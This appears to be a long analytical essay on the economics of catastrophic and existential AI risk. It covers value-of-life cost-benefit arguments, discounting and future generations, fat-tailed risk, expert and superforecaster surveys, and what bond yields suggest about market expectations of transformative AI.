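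He also suggests a comparison with climate change, a more predictable and concrete danger than AI risk. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on preventing and limiting climate change, so a rich country can sustain spending of around 1 per cent of GDP on a long-term risk. But this doesn't show that AI safety has an equally good use for the money.

### From one life to all lives

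The value of a statistical life works best for small risks, but that limit matters less here because Jones's utility function makes larger sacrifices increasingly painful. Treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths is more doubtful, as it is in his analysis of the AI gamble.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, her published comment on the paper, asks whether governments behave as if this were so. She uses asteroids as a test, because a large one could also kill everyone. By her estimate, the yearly chance of an impact that would destroy the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million, and American efforts since 2015, including a successful test of deflecting an asteroid in 2022, have halved it. Over ten years the reduction is 1.2 in 100,000, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. The value per American life at which this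 just breaks even is

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million

Jones's corresponding benchmark is $7.5 million. If the spending reflects what Americans want, they value protection from this kind of catastrophe at about a tenth of what they pay to avoid ordinary risks.

Chevalier offers two explanations. People may really consider extinction less bad than the same number of separate deaths, or they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 survey only 9 per cent of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Her halving of the risk is also a guess, as she acknowledges. The calculation describes what governments have been willing to pay, so it cannot settle what they should pay.

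Some feared outcomes of AI would not kill anyone. Lashkari lists mass unemployment, an extreme concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of meaningful work. The value of a statistical life does not measure these harms, and including them would raise the amount worth spending.

### The cost-benefit case for governments

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* starts with a list of things a government could buy to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The whole programme would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the programme would reduce the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

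The rest is standard government accounting. With a world population of under nine billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley then choose figures that work against their conclusion. They take the lowest value of life in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Then they assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount by 7 per cent a year:

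$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even if no one else's benefits are counted. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than five times the costs. Also valuing a life at $11.8 million and using a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the benefits to more than twenty times the costs.

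The weak point is again the estimate of effectiveness. To defend the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit the present evidence. This modest-sounding claim is a judgement. On their cautious figures, the programme stops paying for itself if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. The margin also shrinks if the government uses a stricter standard from medicine, which values a year of healthy life at $100,000. The benefit is then $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

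Most of the programme has better support than this. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and they would be worth having even if a pandemic could never kill billions. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost each year. This argument does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

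AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion in the same list, or $1 billion a year. One per cent of GDP, which Jones considers justified in most of his scenarios, is more than $310 billion a year. Both papers conclude that governments spend too little, but Shulman and Thornley's figures provide almost no evidence about spending on AI at the scale Jones has in mind.

They also differ sharply on how much a dollar reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers an American's risk of death about twelve times as much per dollar as even the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline. If spending on AI safety worked that well and the risk were 1 per cent, Jones's model, with the cost counted in every year, would justify spending about 2 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Whether AI safety spending could work that well is unknown, since most of the programme's money goes to familiar goods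 such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring.

Both papers had predecessors. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner tried to put a monetary value on humanity. Walsh (2017) reports in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids* that Posner valued a life at $2 million, far below the $9.1 million that American agencies were using by 2017. Even at the lower figure, eight billion lives come to $16 quadrillion, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $16 billion to the world.

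Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) also uses the value of life to argue for large spending. Shulman and Thornley object that it counts the lives of future generations but applies a cost-effectiveness threshold that governments use for people now alive. If future people outnumber present ones a thousand to one, a project can pass the threshold while giving the taxpayers who fund it a thousandth of the benefit normally required. Most citizens would reject the resulting budget.

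### What governments and companies spend now

There are no reliable totals for spending on AI safety, partly because it is hard to say what should count. Work that makes a model follow instructions may reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it also makes the product easier to sell. The available figures are small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in research grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. NASA's 2025 budget for planetary defence was roughly $300 million, about fifteen times as much. In a blog post about their paper, Growiec and Prettner describe current spending on existential risk from AI as "close to zero dollars", and Jones said in an interview that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

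He could be right about that even though his estimates are too high. Suppose the world already spends $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk from AI, fifty times those grants. That is about 0.003 per cent of American GDP. Another $1 billion would be worth its cost to Americans alone if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. No experiment could detect such a small change, so a funder has to judge whether the research solves problems that dangerous systems will have, and whether the companies building those systems will use the results.

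## Future generations and competing priorities

Some causes save the lives of people now alive at low cost. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite an estimate that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, so a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives. To save as many of today's eight billion people in expectation, the same sum spent on existential risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000. Counting future people makes the required reduction much smaller. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion more people would live, and a reduction of 1 in 500 million would be enough.

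The second target is 12,500 times easier to meet, which is why some philosophers rank existential risk above every other cause. Their ranking assumes that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, that additional good lives make the world better, that other good deeds have no comparably lasting effects, and that if humanity survives this century, it will probably survive many more.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

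The term θg in the Ramsey rule discounts a future dollar because people will be richer. With growth of 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be seven times as rich, and at θ = 2 an additional dollar will do them about a fiftieth as much good as it would do people today. Their wealth is no reason to care less about whether they live at all, so someone can set pure time preference, ρ, at zero and still discount money.

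The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, found no ethical reason to count people for less because they are born later. It still set ρ at 0.1 per cent a year because humanity might go extinct before the benefits of climate policy arrive. Stern's ρ is therefore a hazard rate, and it implies an almost 10 per cent chance of extinction per century. With θ at 1 and growth of about 1.3 per cent, this ρ gives a discount rate for money of 1.4 per cent.

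Nordhaus and other economists replied that discount rates should match what people reveal in markets, where capital earned around 6 per cent. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that work in macroeconomics and finance suggests a ρ of 2 to 5 per cent. Nordhaus illustrated the dispute with an imaginary flaw in the climate that costs 0.1 per cent of consumption every year for ever, starting in 200 years. With log utility, the total loss is

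0.001 × e^(−200ρ) / ρ

At Stern's ρ this comes to 0.82, the utility people lose by giving up 56 per cent of one year's consumption. They should accept that sacrifice today to prevent a small loss that begins two centuries later. At the ρ of 1.5 per cent that Nordhaus was using, they should give up only 0.3 per cent.

Another argument for market rates does not depend on impatience. A dollar invested at 5 per cent grows to about $130 in a century. A climate project that turns a dollar into $4 over the same period passes Stern's test, but future people would be better off with the investment. Stern's defenders answer that market rates reflect how people make trade-offs within their own lives, and that unborn people cannot take part in those trade-offs. When the danger is extinction, the investment argument is much weaker, because people who never exist cannot benefit from savings. Investing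 now to buy more safety later could still make sense, but only if the catastrophe does not come first.

If yearly welfare stays constant, the choice of rate has these effects:

| Yearly rate | Who uses or suggests it | Share of total weight after the first century | Value of the whole future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Yew-Kwang Ng, as a hazard rate | 99% | 10,000 |
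| 0.1% | Stern, as a hazard rate | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus | 22% | 67 |
| 3% | Growiec and Prettner | 5% | 33 |

Ng's figure comes from the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which reports his view that Stern's hazard rate is at least ten times too high. The post adds that someone who finds both estimates equally credible should adopt a rate much closer to Ng's. Humanity's expected survival time is 1,000 years under Stern's rate and 10,000 under Ng's. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant annual rate of 0.018 per cent. This is closer to Ng's rate because most of the expected years come from the case where humanity lasts longer.

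### Whether unborn people count

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. If only effects on people who will exist anyway count, the second outcome is worse than the first by 7.9 billion deaths, and the third is worse than the second by another 80 million. On the view that more good lives make the world better, the loss of all the survivors' descendants also counts against the third outcome. Parfit held this view and thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was by far the greater.

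Critics of that view point out that a couple who choose not to have children don't seem to wrong anyone. The view also implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which Parfit himself called the repugnant conclusion.

The rival view has an equally awkward consequence. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. Taken strictly, the view gives no reason to protect people in 2300 from a ruined climate if a different policy would have led to different people. Most economists who worry about climate change would reject that conclusion.

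A compromise is to give future lives some weight, but less than present ones. Even at one per cent of the weight of a present life, 100 trillion future lives would count for 125 times as much as everyone now alive. Moderate doubts about the value of creating people therefore make little difference if the future is likely to be that large. Giving future lives no weight does make a difference, but extinction would still matter. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, another forum post, points out that it would mean billions of premature deaths, and Jones bases his calculation only on people now alive. But without the weight on future lives, a billion dollars would have to reduce existential risk by 1 in 40,000 to do as much good as spending it on malaria.

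### Whether only extinction is permanent

The comparison with bed nets assumed that saving a child has no effects beyond that child's life, but she may have children and grandchildren. Alexandrie and Eden ask whether such effects fade over time, as the usual argument for prioritising extinction prevention assumes.

They suppose that governments spend on each danger until the last dollar brings the same short-term benefit everywhere. A donor who cares about the long run then does most good per dollar where this ratio is highest:

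long-term value ratio = percentage of all present and future lives lost / percentage of present lives lost

For extinction, both percentages are 100, so the ratio is 1. If a war killed half of humanity and the population soon recovered, the ratio would be close to zero. If the population instead stayed forever at half of what it would otherwise have been, the ratio would be 1, and preventing the war would be as good a use of the donor's money as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden write in a summary of the 2025 version that the case for putting extinction first requires at least a partial recovery.

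Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have. Standard models of fertility disagree about this:

| Model | How survivors respond | Effect on later population |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Each has more land and resources, so they have more children until resources are scarce again | Full recovery |
| Social norms | They have families of the customary size | No recovery |
| Barro–Becker | Higher wages make children more affordable but also make the time spent on them more costly | Partial recovery or further decline |

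In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro–Becker model, the population partly recovers if a catastrophe kills less than about 13 per cent of people. Above that, the cost of parents' time dominates, and the final population loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of final to initial loss is highest when the catastrophe kills roughly 35 per cent.

In all the models without fixed natural resources, a disaster that destroys people and capital in the same proportion permanently lowers the population's path. If half the workers and half the factories disappear, wages and wealth per person stay the same, so survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays at half the level it would otherwise have reached. A war could therefore reduce the population permanently, whereas a pandemic that kills as many people but leaves the buildings standing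 might have a smaller or larger lasting effect.

The same mechanism applies to saving lives. Saving a life with bed nets costs $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000, so the combined programme saves 0.0022 lives per $100. If this raises the population permanently by the same proportion, and if the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, the eventual gain is 275 billion lives per $100. For comparison, Alexandrie and Eden use estimates of 200 million lives per $100 spent on biosecurity and 300,000 per $100 spent on detecting asteroids.

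They warn against taking this calculation literally. It implies that each life saved today leads to 125 trillion later lives. A future with 10²⁴ people would probably require settling space, and its population would eventually depend on how much energy and matter people could reach. In such a Malthusian future, one more person today makes no lasting difference to population size. If fertility instead stays too low for humanity ever to reach those limits, it is more plausible that saving a life today adds later lives, but far fewer future lives are at stake.

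The assumption about governments is also doubtful. Shulman and Thornley believe governments neglect extinction risk even by the standards of present voters. If they are right, a dollar spent reducing that risk does more good than the ratio implies.

In a Malthusian world, preventing extinction also competes with other priorities, such as permanently increasing the supply of resources. As the universe expands, about one five-billionth of the part we can reach moves out of reach each year. On this account, delaying space settlement by a year is as bad as a 1-in-5-billion chance of extinction, so even a slight gain in safety would justify the delay.

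### How long the survivors survive

Getting through this century is worth less if humanity is likely to die out in the next. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, turns this into a calculation. Let every century of human existence be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in each one. People who have just survived a century have gained v, and they have a chance of 1 − r of being in the same position a century later. The total value of reaching that point, F, is therefore

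F = v + (1 − r)F

which gives F = v/r. An action that reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later risks alone, raises the chance of survival by fr. Its value is

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. If humanity is in greater danger, the same proportional cut saves it more often, but the future it saves is shorter. For an action that halves this century's risk:

| Risk per century | Extra chance of survival | Value of surviving, in centuries | Gain, in centuries |
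|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 1 point | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 500 | 0.5 |

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. If an action cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about the risk makes the action less valuable. A one-point cut is worth half a century when the risk is 2 per cent, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

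Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, though the value of a reduction, fv, can still be large. With eight billion people, cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent of its level gains eight billion years of life, equivalent to 100 million lives of 80 years. Saving that many people with bed nets would cost $500 billion, if there were enough people to save. But cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level gains less than one year of one person's life. Constant risk makes an enormous future very unlikely, so such a tiny reduction does not have enormous expected value.

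If future centuries will be more valuable than this one, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger, but mainly for those who think the risk is low. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, counting from the present one, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth as much as 50 present centuries when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only half a present century when it is 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of the number, the figures are about 50,000 and 4.5. Cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would not add much for a pessimist either. With a risk of 20 per cent per century and no growth in value, it would be worth just over half a present century.

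A time of perils changes the result. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and a much lower q afterwards. The value of the same action becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is never more than fv. The second multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe era. For a 10 per cent cut in a present risk of 20 per cent, the gain in centuries is:

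| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad gives 160 centuries in his text for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give 16. Either way, high value requires a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. He compares facing a 20 per cent daily chance of dying for only a weekend with facing it for a year. Someone facing the weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone facing the year will almost certainly die whatever she does today.

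If the danger is brief, pessimism about current risk strengthens the case for action. When only this century is dangerous, the value of cutting its existential risk, r, by a given percentage rises almost in proportion to r.

The evidence for a time of perils is weak, but the hypothesis matters even to someone who doubts it. If she gives the best case in the table a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent, she should value the action at about 16 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries if she were sure of the constant risk. The best case would become unimportant only if its probability were well below one in a thousand. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to consider humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Thorstad's calculation is correct, but it drastically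 lowers the priority of existential risk only for people who can almost rule out a safe future.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Unlikely outcomes can dominate a calculation even when it excludes future generations. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change with his "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

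If θ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. If each further halving of future consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 times as much to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future as the previous halving did. The contributions therefore shrink, and their sum is finite. If each halving is instead a third as likely as the one before, each contribution is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 times the last, and the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost everything they have to pass a little more wealth on to the future.

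A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Far enough out, each further halving is almost as likely as the one before, so the sum is infinite for any fixed θ above zero. Weitzman argues that fat tails are normal when people have little experience of a danger. Researchers could dismiss the extremes if they knew how widely outcomes vary, but they have to estimate this from limited data. The variation might be much greater than they think, and allowing for that possibility makes the tail fat.

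Weitzman estimated a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C, based on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He called these figures wildly uncertain. They now look high, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5°C.

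Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem holds only if an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero and consumption is likely enough to fall that low. If no outcome is worse than death, and death counts as zero, people cannot lose more in a catastrophe than all the welfare they would otherwise have. A 1 per cent chance of extinction then reduces the expected value of the future by 1 per cent, a finite loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle.

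Weitzman also sets a limit, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. He expects this value to be so large that it affects climate policy more than the discount rate does. The infinity therefore shows that the result depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and valuing civilisation requires deciding how much future generations count.

### Several catastrophes at once

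Weitzman's reasoning applies to any danger that people have little experience of, so it could also justify spending almost unlimited resources on protection against engineered viruses or AI. Martin and Pindyck show that even when the justified spending on each danger is finite, the dangers cannot be evaluated one by one.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both today and at that date. With θ = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −1/c today plus −1/c at the later date:

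| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40 per cent of consumption to avert either catastrophe alone. That is more than the cost, but society still does best by averting only one. After paying to avert the first, people are poorer today and expect to be richer later, so they would pay only 33 per cent of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the cost.

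Their general model has many kinds of catastrophe, each of which strikes at random and permanently lowers consumption. If w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert one kind, and τ is the share it actually costs, let

B = (1 − w)^(1−θ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−θ) − 1

For θ above 1, the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / product of the (1 + K)s

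The benefits add up because each kind of catastrophe contributes a separate term to the expected loss, and averting it removes that term. The costs multiply because each programme takes a share of what the others leave. It follows that taking the best project first can lead to the wrong set. Suppose that averting catastrophe 1 is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting catastrophe 2 or 3 is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. At θ = 2 the scores are:

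| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Only 1 | 1.33 |
| Only 2 or only 3 | 1.28 |
| 1 and one of the others | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

With log utility these complications disappear, and society should avert every catastrophe for which w exceeds τ. They also matter little when there are few projects and all are small relative to the economy.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real dangers, using estimates they describe as rough. At θ = 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At θ = 4, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Greater curvature (a higher θ) favours averting rare, severe events over frequent, milder ones.

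Their model covers catastrophes that leave people alive but poorer. With extinction, the benefits of prevention can interact in the opposite way. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity this century. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent, and removing the other as well raises it from 50 to 100, so the second project is worth twice as much once the first has succeeded. A government that protects its people from extinction by a virus therefore has more reason to protect them from extinction by AI, provided it can still afford both.

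## Estimating probabilities from experts, trends and markets

Growth models can show what follows from a given probability of explosion or extinction, but the probability has to come from outside the model. Neither event has happened in recorded history, so economists can't estimate its probability from past frequency. Instead, they ask experts, extend trends, or infer probabilities from prices in financial markets.

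### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues answered a survey about the future of the technology. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause in the question | Median probability | Share answering at least 10% |
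|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The event in the second row is a special case of the one in the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10 per cent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent when the share answering at least 10 per cent passes half. That share differs by only four points between the first two questions.

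The same thing may explain an apparent rise in concern since then. AI Impacts ran the next round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the new median for the first question as 10 per cent, double the earlier one. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

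The choice between median and mean can change the answer to a policy question. In Jones's model with θ at 2, the highest risk worth taking for an AI that brings infinite consumption is 7.1 per cent. The 2023 median is below that limit, while the 2023 mean and both newer figures are above it. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure for an expected-value calculation, because the median ignores how high the highest estimates are. But a few people who answer 90 per cent without much thought can raise the mean considerably.

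For a growth explosion, the evidence is less direct. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and in the newer round the date was 2042. Their median estimates of the chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically after that point were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Multiplying the 2023 figures gives at least a 10 per cent chance of such an acceleration by 2049 and 40 per cent by 2077. This calculation is crude because medians from separate questions can't strictly be multiplied. Even if technological progress did accelerate, weak links could keep output from growing as fast as technology.

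### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part in 2023, and 10 per cent in the newer round. To limit the resulting bias, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that only about a tenth of participants had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Activists are therefore unlikely to dominate the sample.

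Selection can have a very large effect on results when people attend because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer to almost the same question, before the event began, was between 40 and 60 per cent. The AI Impacts surveys have a smaller selection problem, since they probably under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the estimates. Some of those staff are very worried. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, mentions the head of an Anthropic safety team who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

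Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another criticism, that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. There is good evidence that wording affects answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to small numbers, but wording affects their answers too. Those asked to name the year in which the chance of all-round machine superiority would reach 50 per cent chose a date 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

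Some of the most alarming headlines result from how "catastrophic" is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if present practice continues. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction.

Superforecasters, who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars over a few months or years, are less pessimistic than experts. In a 2022 tournament, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts and 4.75 per cent for specialists in existential risk. Their record is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, though predicting an election is very different from predicting human extinction. They also underestimated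 AI progress in the same tournament, giving a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

More recent panels suggest that superforecasters have changed their minds about how fast AI will advance, but not necessarily about its dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. If superforecasters still think extinction is very unlikely, doubts about near-term progress can't be the main reason.

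Extinction forecasts have no track record, and forecasters have little incentive to be accurate. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 per cent, with AI accounting for 8 percentage points. They caution that forecasters lose nothing by predicting survival, because nobody will be left to score them if they are wrong. Individual experts' estimates, which are not scored, range from 0 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100 per cent for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

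### Why economists expect less

Economists mostly forecast much smaller effects from AI than AI researchers do. Weak links are one reason, but much of the gap exists because the two groups answer different questions.

AI researchers usually estimate what machines will be able to do, while economists start from whole jobs and industries and estimate how much output will grow. The researchers themselves become far more cautious when they think about jobs. Asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median date of 2116, 69 years later than their date for every *task*. The two conditions are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. One plausible reason is that people thinking of a whole job remember awkward parts that a list of tasks leaves out.

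The two groups also start from different histories. Economists naturally start from the long record of steady American growth, which continued through electrification and the computer. AI researchers have spent the past decade watching systems improve much faster than that. Each group has erred in the direction its history would suggest. Forecasters who relied on the past underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics, while AI researchers such as Hinton overestimated how quickly it would replace radiologists.

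People with different central forecasts can also agree about extreme outcomes. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 20 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth has a median forecast of 2 per cent and a mean forecast of 7.6 per cent. An economist who publishes only the 2 per cent median may share most of a researcher's beliefs about a growth explosion.

Putting the same questions to both groups would help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute whose experts include economists and computer scientists. According to the corrected version of *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that rapid AI progress was the closest description of events. Readers had misread this figure as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but an expert could be certain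 that 23 per cent of the panel would choose rapid progress and still be sure that most would choose a slower scenario.

### Extending trends

Forecasts from trends are less objective than they look, because someone has to choose which trend to extend and what level it must reach. Grace and colleagues list the median dates that several formal models give for human-level or transformative AI. A model that compares AI with the computation in biological brains gives 2052, one based on copying a human brain gives 2064, and others give dates after 2100 or after 3000.

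A narrower trend, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, gives a clearer forecast. By METR's measure, the best AI systems in April 2026 could complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, with 80 per cent success. Reaching eight hours requires 2.4 doublings, which would take until September 2027 if the length doubles every seven months, as METR estimates it did from 2019 to 2025. The trend would therefore have to slow sharply for the median expert's date of 2030 to be right.

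The probability of a growth explosion also depends on weak links and on how hard ideas are to find, so even a perfect forecast of this trend would not determine it. Trends in the national accounts, like those Nordhaus tested, are more direct evidence of a growth explosion but would probably change much later. There is no trend from which to extrapolate the probability of extinction.

### What interest rates should reveal

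Investors have money at stake, unlike people who answer surveys. If they expected either a growth explosion or extinction, long-term interest rates should show it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and so do people who expect to be dead. When everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, the interest rate has to rise. Adding a hazard rate h to the Ramsey rule gives

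r = ρ + h + θg

With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, the real interest rate is:

| Expected growth | No hazard | Hazard of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% |

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. When they first published it in January 2023, the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of about 1.5 per cent, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or deadly, within the next few decades. Across countries and over time, they found that long-term real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. There is less evidence that extinction risk raises rates, though studies from the Cold War found that people saved less when they were more afraid of nuclear war.

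Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not regard a growth explosion as nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors see a 10 per cent chance of one. Suppose growth is 2 per cent for ten years and then either stays there or jumps permanently to 10 per cent. The middle column shows the thirty-year interest rate for each probability of the jump. The last column shows the rate if growth stays at 2 per cent but humanity may die out before the bond pays.

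| Probability | Rate with a possible explosion | Rate with possible extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% | Nobody would buy the bond |

The effect is small at first because a bond's price depends on the average value of its payment across possible futures. A 10 per cent chance that the payment will be worthless lowers the price by 10 per cent, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly rate over thirty years. A 10 per cent chance of the jump could not add more than that, even if growth became infinite afterwards.

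Ordinary influences on interest rates are larger. By 2025 the thirty-year real rate had risen to around 2.5 per cent. In this example, a rise of one percentage point would mean that the probability of an explosion had gone from zero to about a third. Bigger government deficits and tighter central bank policy explain the rise at least as well.

Traders who expect human extinction also have little to gain from betting on it. A trader who is sure that humanity will end in twenty years can borrow for thirty and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much they will lend without security, and she gains only twenty years of higher spending. She could instead bet that bond prices will fall. This pays if other investors come to share her fear before the end, but loses money if they never do, even if she is right. An investor who expects a growth explosion has more reason to trade because she would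 be alive to collect, though the winnings would matter less to her if everyone were rich.

### Bond yields after AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi compared American bond yields before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Government deficits change little in a few days, so a consistent movement in yields after many releases is more likely to be a response to AI news. Yields on long-term government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks.

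This is the opposite of what growing belief in a growth explosion should produce. In the standard model with one representative person, the result means that investors lowered their forecasts of growth, or came to see extinction or a world without scarcity as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty about growth did not explain the result.

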